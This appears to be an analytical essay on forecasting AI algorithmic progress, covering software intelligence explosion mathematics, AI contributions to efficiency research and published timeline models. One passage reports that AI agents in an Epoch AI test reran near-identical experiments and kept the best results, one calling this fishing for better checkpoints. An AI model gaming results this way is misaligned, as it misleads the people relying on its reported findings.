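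Algorithms still matter under Sutton's lesson, because a method has to be able to use the extra compute. The lesson favours improvements whose gains grow with scale over those that help a small program but stop helping as it grows. It also gives a reason to doubt that researchers will make large gains by careful design alone.

Steven Byrnes expects a large algorithmic gain that needs very little compute. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he predicts that language models will never be able to do tasks such as founding and running a large company by themselves. He expects a different kind of AI, closer to the brain's learning algorithm, to do so, and guesses that it could train from scratch to human level on roughly one gaming graphics card. He also puts the training compute at a thousandth of what developers used for language models in 2022. A card that did 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would do about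 3 × 10²¹ in a year, a thirty-thousandth of the number used in the largest known training runs.

Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex. It consists of about 100 million similar units, and the instructions for building it fit in a fairly small genome. The same brain design let people invent farming, science and computers. Byrnes infers that there is a fairly simple learning algorithm nobody has discovered yet.

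The brain is good evidence that such an algorithm exists, but much weaker evidence that a graphics card would be enough to run it. Byrnes's estimate of the compute needed depends on his opinions about which calculations the brain performs. A modern card can meet Moravec's old estimate of 10 trillion operations a second for the whole brain, but Cotra's anchors imply that training would take at least a million times as much compute as Byrnes expects.

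Byrnes argues that a valuable algorithm could exist without anyone having found it yet, because some problems are just hard. He concedes that profitable technologies rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier. His example of a hard problem is the Riemann hypothesis, which a large prize and the promise of lasting fame had not been enough to get proved. Researchers proved it with AI in November 2026. The proof fits his point that a solution can exist for a long time before anyone finds it, but it counts against his prediction that language models will be no more important in finding the new method than earlier research tools such as search engines.

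In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes also estimates that the core learning algorithm of language models has improved little since 2018, and he takes this as a sign that researchers quickly get close to a method's limit. He thinks large gains come from changing the method, and that the new method would then need little further work, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years, to go from unimpressive to superhuman. He does not consider the analogy with language models strong evidence. A better reason to expect quick progress is that researchers could run experiments quickly if training takes little compute.

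Sutton and Byrnes disagree less than they seem to. Byrnes's algorithm would be a general learning method with little human knowledge built in, which is what Sutton recommends. Sutton's history shows that such methods beat hand-built ones as compute grows, but it doesn't show how much compute the best possible learning method would need.

### Could AI accelerate research on a fixed stock of chips?

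Suppose AI systems could do all the work of AI researchers. Better algorithms would let a company run more or smarter AI researchers on the chips it already had, and these would find still better algorithms. Forecasters call a runaway version of this loop a software intelligence explosion. Whether it would run away depends on a parameter that Epoch AI calls the returns to software research, written r. If doubling all the research done so far multiplies efficiency by 2^r, then

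A = R^r

where A is efficiency and R is cumulative research, both measured relative to a starting point. With a fixed stock of chips and only AI researchers, new research happens at a rate proportional to A, so

dR/dt = k × R^r

where k is a constant. Each doubling of R then takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the previous one. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
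|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 17 months | 24 months | 34 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.5 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

If the value is above 1, progress keeps accelerating until it reaches a limit that the formula doesn't include. If it is below 1, the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than the AI researchers' ability to find them, so the growth rate falls.

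Forecasters estimate r from history by dividing the logarithm of the yearly gain in efficiency by the logarithm of the yearly growth in cumulative research. If both grew threefold a year, r is 1. If efficiency grew tenfold with the same growth in research, r is 2.1, so faster measured progress makes an explosion look more likely. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, and Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson noted that these estimates use the threefold rate from Ho and colleagues' 2024 study. Anson Ho has since guessed that efficiency grows tenfold a year.

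But this calculation attributes the whole gain to research, including the part that came from using known algorithms in larger training runs. That part would stop in a software intelligence explosion, where by definition the stock of chips hardly grows. Forethought notes in its article on data bottlenecks that if progress would be half as fast with constant training compute, the estimate of r also halves. In the example, r falls from 2.1 to 1.05. The two corrections nearly cancel, and the result is so close to 1 that a small error in either could put r below 1.

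Ho thinks the second correction matters more. He considers an explosion less likely than he did before reviewing the evidence, though he still sees a roughly 15% chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year. Forethought agrees that this bottleneck could "very plausibly" prevent an explosion. Past experiments also relied on growing compute. Some models of an explosion account for that, but Ho knows of none that treats larger training runs as a source of the measured gain.

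Progress from better data might avoid the problem, because developers can write better practice tasks for reinforcement learning without enlarging the training run. Forethought expects this to get harder once AI passes the best human experts, because people can no longer supply better examples and AI has to produce them itself. New techniques would also lack the millions of human-written explanations from which models learned about the Transformer. Forethought argues that these obstacles slow every step by a similar proportion. If three steps would have taken 12, 8 and 6 months and each now takes 50% longer, they take 18, 12 and 9 months, so progress still accelerates. In the formula, these obstacles lower k, while dependence on larger runs lowers r.

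That distinction holds only if the obstacles stay proportional. If producing better data gets steadily harder as AI improves, r falls too. The historical data can't show whether this will happen, because it all comes from a period when human experts could still supply better examples.

### What AI systems have found so far

AI's clearest contributions to training efficiency are constant-factor gains. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to propose and repeatedly revise programs, had made a kernel used in training its Gemini models 23% faster. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a chip, in this case matrix multiplication. The change cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. A 23% speedup reduces the kernel's own running time by 19%, so the kernel must have taken up only about 5% of training time, and even an infinitely fast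 version would have saved no more than that. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide the multiplication into pieces for the chip, but the number of FLOP needed for training stayed about the same.

*An apple picking model for AI R&D* reports that an AI method produced a kernel for AlphaFold more than 15% better than the best human versions. The human experts who set the task said its strategy resembled that of the best human entries but was "executed better". The human-designed optimizer Muon changed how the model learns and cut training time in the NanoGPT speedrun by 21%, from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, while the AI agents in the speedrun's optimizer contest cut the number of steps by only 2%.

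AI has also found algorithms whose running time grows more slowly with input size. The 2026 proofs on shortest paths and matrix multiplication are important theoretical results, but the algorithms save almost no computation at practical sizes. Most of the measured progress up to 2023 came from training methods whose gains grow with compute, and none of these discoveries is a new method of that kind.

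Epoch AI tested directly whether AI can invent a training method. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 GPU-hours to improve on a strong existing post-training method. Epoch compared their results with SDPO, a recent human invention that neither had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower, and it achieved 15% when training time was held equal. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older techniques. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments and kept the best results, so part of the improvement they reported was chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". The test therefore found no new algorithmic gain.

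Two newer models fell short of the original result even though they had probably learned about SDPO in training, so lack of ideas was not the only problem. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly reimplementing SDPO, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but gave up after several failed experiments. Similarly, agents in the case studies in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* did well where success was easy to check and much less well on open-ended questions. But SDPO is a single hard task, which is weak evidence of how often AI would succeed across many easier ones.

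AI can also speed up research without inventing a method, by writing code and running experiments for people who have the ideas. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which looks at this broader effect, METR's staff studied internal data and interviewed about 15 employees over 11 weeks. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, measured mainly by Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's combined capability score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the rate at 1.9 times that of March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

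Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the current acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI. If that is right, software progress must have more than doubled in speed. For example, if physical compute had been growing 3.6-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold, effective compute would have been growing 10.8-fold. If the capability score rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, doubling the score's pace would require effective compute to grow about 117-fold a year. With physical compute still growing 3.6-fold, efficiency would have to grow about 32-fold.

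That illustration depends on an uncertain estimate. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give an acceleration of 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the scores of Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump followed by a return to the old pace, but thinks the scores of unreleased models rule that out. Outsiders cannot check most of the case, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

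METR found an acceleration in overall progress, which could include any mix of constant-factor gains, scale-dependent gains and better data. Anthropic's training compute was also still growing at the time. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but it could not observe what would happen to Anthropic's progress if the company stopped adding chips. The doubled pace is also not enough to determine r, because it could come from a modest increase in research effort with high returns or a huge increase with low returns.

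## How can a forecast allow for both steady gains and breakthroughs?

A forecaster can use separate inputs for steady gains and breakthroughs, and choose whether the steady gains depend on compute. The example below uses invented round numbers to show how much each choice matters.

Suppose a capability needs 10³⁰ FLOP at today's efficiency and the largest training run so far used 10²⁷, so the gap is a factor of 1,000. Training compute has been growing fourfold a year and efficiency threefold. Two explanations fit that record equally well:

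- **Case A:** Researchers find improvements at a steady pace however much compute they have. Efficiency keeps rising threefold a year.
- **Case B:** Researchers find improvements by running experiments, and the compute for experiments grows in step with the largest run. Efficiency rises as C^0.79, because 4^0.79 is about 3.

Effective compute grows 12-fold a year in both cases and closes the gap in ln(1,000)/ln(12), or about 2.8 years. The cases differ only when the growth of compute changes. If compute growth falls to twofold a year, effective compute grows sixfold a year in Case A but only about 3.5-fold in Case B, where efficiency growth also slows.

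| Yearly growth in compute | Years to close the gap, Case A | Years to close the gap, Case B |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 2-fold | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| None | 6.3 | Never |

### Adding breakthroughs

Suppose breakthroughs arrive at random, once every nine years on average, and each cuts the compute needed 100-fold. The chance of at least one within t years is 1 − e^(−t/9), which is 28% for three years.

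One breakthrough leaves only a tenfold gap, which growth of 12-fold a year closes within 11 months of today. A breakthrough in year 2 would therefore bring the capability immediately. But there is only a 27% chance that one comes before steady gains close the whole gap, so the median date stays at 2.8 years. The possibility of a breakthrough does raise the chance of arrival within two years from zero to 20%. If compute stops growing in Case B, it takes two breakthroughs to close the gap, and the median wait for the second is 15 years.

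A forecaster who doesn't know which case is right, or how compute will change, can average over the possibilities. The next table gives equal weight to the six combinations above.

| Chance of arrival within | Steady gains only | With breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0% | 14% |
| 3 years | 33% | 48% |
| 5 years | 50% | 66% |
| 10 years | 83% | 88% |

This calculation adds breakthroughs to the threefold rate, which is right only if that rate comes from a period without any. A 100-fold gain every nine years averages 1.67-fold a year. If the threefold rate already includes such gains, steady progress accounts for only about 1.8-fold a year. With compute still growing fourfold a year, Case A then takes 3.5 years without a breakthrough, and there is a 32% chance that a breakthrough brings it sooner. The median moves from 2.8 years to 3.5.

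*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a model where AI does the research. Improvements arrive at random, each multiplies capability by the same factor, and more capable AI finds the next one sooner. Capability eventually becomes infinite. The table shows when that happens for improvements of different sizes, all starting at the same average pace.

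| Each improvement raises capability by | Average date (months) | 5% to 95% range (months) | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 15.5–17.9 | Almost zero |
| 10% | 17.0 | 13.4–21.0 | 0.7% |
| 100% (doubling) | 19.0 | 9.7–31.9 | 14% |
| 900% (tenfold) | 25.2 | 6.9–57.0 | 20% |

Larger improvements make the average date later and the range of dates far wider. These results are illustrations, not forecasts. The model leaves out limits on compute and data, and Li and colleagues note that the size of an improvement doesn't correspond directly to anything in the evidence.

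### How long until the next paradigm?

The one-in-nine-years rate resembles an estimate Scott Alexander made in 2026. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he counts nine years since the Transformer and applies Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that something will last about as long again as it already has. He concludes there is a 25% chance of an equally important paradigm within three years. For an advance as big as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% after about five years.

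The formula behind this is Gott's rule, named after the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott. It gives the chance that something lasts at least another Y times its present age as 1/(1 + Y). Three years is one third of the current paradigm's age, so the paradigm has a 75% chance of lasting that much longer. This nearly matches the worked example because both methods start from a chance of about one in nine a year. Their forecasts differ more over longer periods. The chance of a breakthrough within 27 years is 95% under the constant rate and 75% under Gott's rule.

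*Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) shows that the usual derivations of Gott's rule are flawed, and argues that people should use the rule only when they can't identify a relevant time scale. In 1996, Gott applied it to the Chicago White Sox, who had last won baseball's World Series in 1917. The rule gave them a 10% chance of winning by 2005. Treating them as one of about 30 equally good clubs would have given 26%. They won in 2005. One win can't settle which estimate was better, but only the second took the number of clubs into account. AI forecasters also have information beyond the age of the Transformer, such as how many people are looking for a replacement.

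Even if the rule is sound here, its forecast is very imprecise, with a 95% interval for the next paradigm that runs from 12 weeks to 351 years. Estimating the rate from past events doesn't help much either. If deep learning and the Transformer are two random events in sixteen years, the standard 95% interval for the average wait is 2.2 to 66 years, so the chance of another within three years could be anywhere from 4% to 74%. This assumes that those two are the right events to count. Alexander's list of landmarks also includes reasoning at length before answering, which he dates to 2024. If that was a paradigm, the rule gives a 25% chance of another within eight months.

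It would also be hard to tell whether breakthroughs were becoming more frequent. In Li and colleagues' model, an observer needs to see nine doublings or five tenfold gains to tell a rising rate from a constant one with a 5% error rate. This assumes the observer sees every improvement and knows both the starting rate and how fast it might be rising. AI Impacts' record of sudden jumps, measured in years of progress, can't supply the missing breakthrough rate.

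Tom Davidson faced the same shortage of data when he estimated the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) from the failure to build it so far. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains his starting point, Laplace's rule, which gives the chance of success on the next attempt after N failures as 1/(N + 2). Counting one attempt a year since 1956, the rule gives a 1.5% chance for 2022. But in 1956 it would have given a 91% chance of AGI within ten years. Davidson therefore based the starting chance on the record of other ambitious technologies.

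He also varied what counts as an attempt. His central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 was 4% when he counted each year as an attempt, 8% when he counted each 1% increase in total research, and 15% when he counted each 1% increase in the size of the largest training run. Forecasters of breakthroughs must also choose what counts as an attempt. A pause in compute growth would stop breakthroughs if they depend on that growth, as it stops the steady gains in Case B, but it wouldn't change their rate if they depend on calendar time.

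### Does a breakthrough cause a jump?

Alexander's caveats mostly point to an earlier date. He expects growth in the number of researchers to at least offset the difficulty of finding new ideas, and calls the Lindy estimate "a useful upper bound" on the wait. ChatGPT came five years after the Transformer, but he attributes most of that gap to scaling up, which developers have now done.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) is more cautious about the delay. A breakthrough could take many years to matter, because developers may not notice its benefit in small experiments and have to adapt it to existing chips and software. Alexander supposes a company that can test an idea at large scale straight away, which would reduce some of these obstacles. But a method that uses computation very differently could need different chips, making a stock of chips designed for Transformers less useful.

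Alexander also doubts that a new paradigm would cause a jump. He thinks companies will stay with language models as long as scaling them works. If scaling stops working, he expects them to try alternatives until one lets progress continue "from wherever it left off" at about the same rate. On this view, the trend already includes breakthroughs, and a forecaster should not add a separate 100-fold gain. A method that was far better than the old one from the start would break this pattern, and evidence from Go shows that a new method can greatly change how much compute is needed. The 100-fold jump is therefore a reasonable scenario to include, but nobody has good evidence for its size.

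### What published models assume

Cotra's 2020 model used a single rate of algorithmic progress for each path, while Epoch AI's 2023 model draws the rate from a range. Each simulation takes a yearly rate based on image recognition and multiplies it by a guess about how well that rate carries over to transformative AI. With typical settings, efficiency grows about 2.3-fold a year, then slows towards a ceiling of about 160,000 times its level in the early 2020s. The model gave a median date of 2029 for transformative AI and a 10% chance of a date after 2084, though Epoch AI did not present these as its overall view. The range reflects uncertainty about the rate, but within each simulation efficiency follows a smooth curve that does not depend on compute.

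Davidson's later model of AI takeoff and *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI and the economy, also multiply compute by efficiency, but they let AI speed up the research that raises efficiency. *GATE* calls this product, effective compute, a simplification that leaves out many features of algorithmic progress. According to Sarma and colleagues, nobody has systematically replicated or stress-tested either Cotra's model or Davidson's.

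The closest published counterpart to Case B comes from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They forecast METR's time horizon, the length of software task, in human working time, that AI can complete half the time. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. They assume that efficiency A improves through experiments using compute E:

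dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ sets how much extra experiments help. If E grows exponentially, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E, so A grows as E^(λ/β). Case B has the same relationship, with λ/β = 0.79. One cited estimate of λ/β for OpenAI is about 0.95.

If training and experiment compute grow together, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to theirs, so halving compute growth halves the time horizon's growth rate. If the number of researchers keeps growing, the reduction is 45% instead of 50%. Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. In their forecast, AI that completes month-long tasks with 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

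Whitfill and colleagues checked part of their model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose models differ in size but share the same algorithms. The time horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in both, over about four orders of magnitude. There was some sign of diminishing returns, which would lengthen the delays. But this tests how capability depends on compute when algorithms stay the same, and the result would be equally likely in Case A. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that it can't distinguish their model from others with the same property. The model's conclusions depend mostly on the assumption that experiment compute drives algorithmic progress, which rules out a software intelligence explosion from the start. METR's later finding that progress at Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute fits poorly with strict proportionality, unless compute for experiments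 grew faster.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes a model between Cases A and B. Efficiency starts out growing fivefold a year, and its later growth depends on compute and on human work on the tasks AI can't yet do. Compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards. As AI takes over more tasks, people concentrate on the rest, which can offset the slowdown in compute. The other inputs come from ranges based on educated guesses, and METR thinks the model probably can't be tested on past data because AI did so little of the research before 2025.

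The model doesn't represent breakthroughs separately. METR lists "no architectural breakthroughs" among the conditions under which progress could stall, so the model's steady growth may partly depend on breakthroughs continuing to arrive, much as Alexander expects.

The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) also derives efficiency from research effort and compute, but it uses far more inputs. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its creators, asks whether the model should include a yearly chance that a new paradigm changes the slope of the trend. Unlike the breakthrough in the worked example, such a paradigm would bring benefits that kept growing after it arrived. In a 2026 update, the AI Futures Project changed the model so that developers must train a new AI before they benefit from better software, which makes the fastest takeoffs less likely. The project also doubted that a single number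 for training compute can still determine capability.

Models that explicitly include breakthroughs mostly leave compute out or treat it separately. *New version of the Median Group's interactive AI timelines model* describes a forecast based on accumulating insights, or advances that improve AI without using more resources. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) presents an economic model of saving in which transformative AI requires an uncertain number of breakthroughs of varying difficulty, with some chance of a breakthrough each month. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda, lists sudden jumps as a particular challenge for models of AI progress.

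| Model | Algorithmic progress | Slows if compute slows? | Jumps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Single rate on each path | No | No |
| Epoch AI | Rate drawn from a range, with a ceiling | No | No |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Fixed ratio to growth in compute | Yes, in proportion | No |
| METR | Depends on research inputs drawn from ranges | Yes, partly | No |
| *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* | Depends on research inputs drawn from ranges | Yes, partly | No |
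| Li and colleagues | Random improvements that speed up | Compute not included | Yes |

None of the models in this table combines jumps with a limited supply of compute. The worked example combines the two crudely, and a forecaster could add the same random gains to any of the simulations.

### Counting the same gain twice

With any of these models, a forecaster can easily count the same gain twice. Epoch AI's hardware estimate includes gains from fitting chips to AI, at about 26% a year up to a limit of 250-fold. Some of these gains come from using less precise numbers, which lets a chip do more operations a second. Forecasters who measure algorithmic progress by the falling cost of training will count those gains again. Removing 26% a year from the worked example's efficiency rate would move the date from 2.8 years away to 3.1. Forecasters can avoid double counting by measuring algorithmic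 progress in operations and counting the price or speed of those operations only under hardware.

Multiplying improvements that overlap causes a larger error. Suppose two new techniques each cut compute needs 10-fold on their own but only 20-fold together. A forecaster who multiplies them expects a 100-fold saving and a date 0.9 years away, when the correct date is 1.6 years away. Gundlach's team found this kind of overlap when they reverted several Transformer components at once, so a forecaster should use a test of the whole combination where one exists.

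A rate measured against an old reference algorithm can cause an even bigger error, because the anchor of 10³⁰ FLOP already includes today's advantage over that algorithm. In the extreme case, the whole threefold gain comes from today's design's advantage over Gundlach and colleagues' LSTM growing as runs get larger. Efficiency relative to today's algorithms then isn't rising, and compute growth alone has to close the gap, which takes five years.
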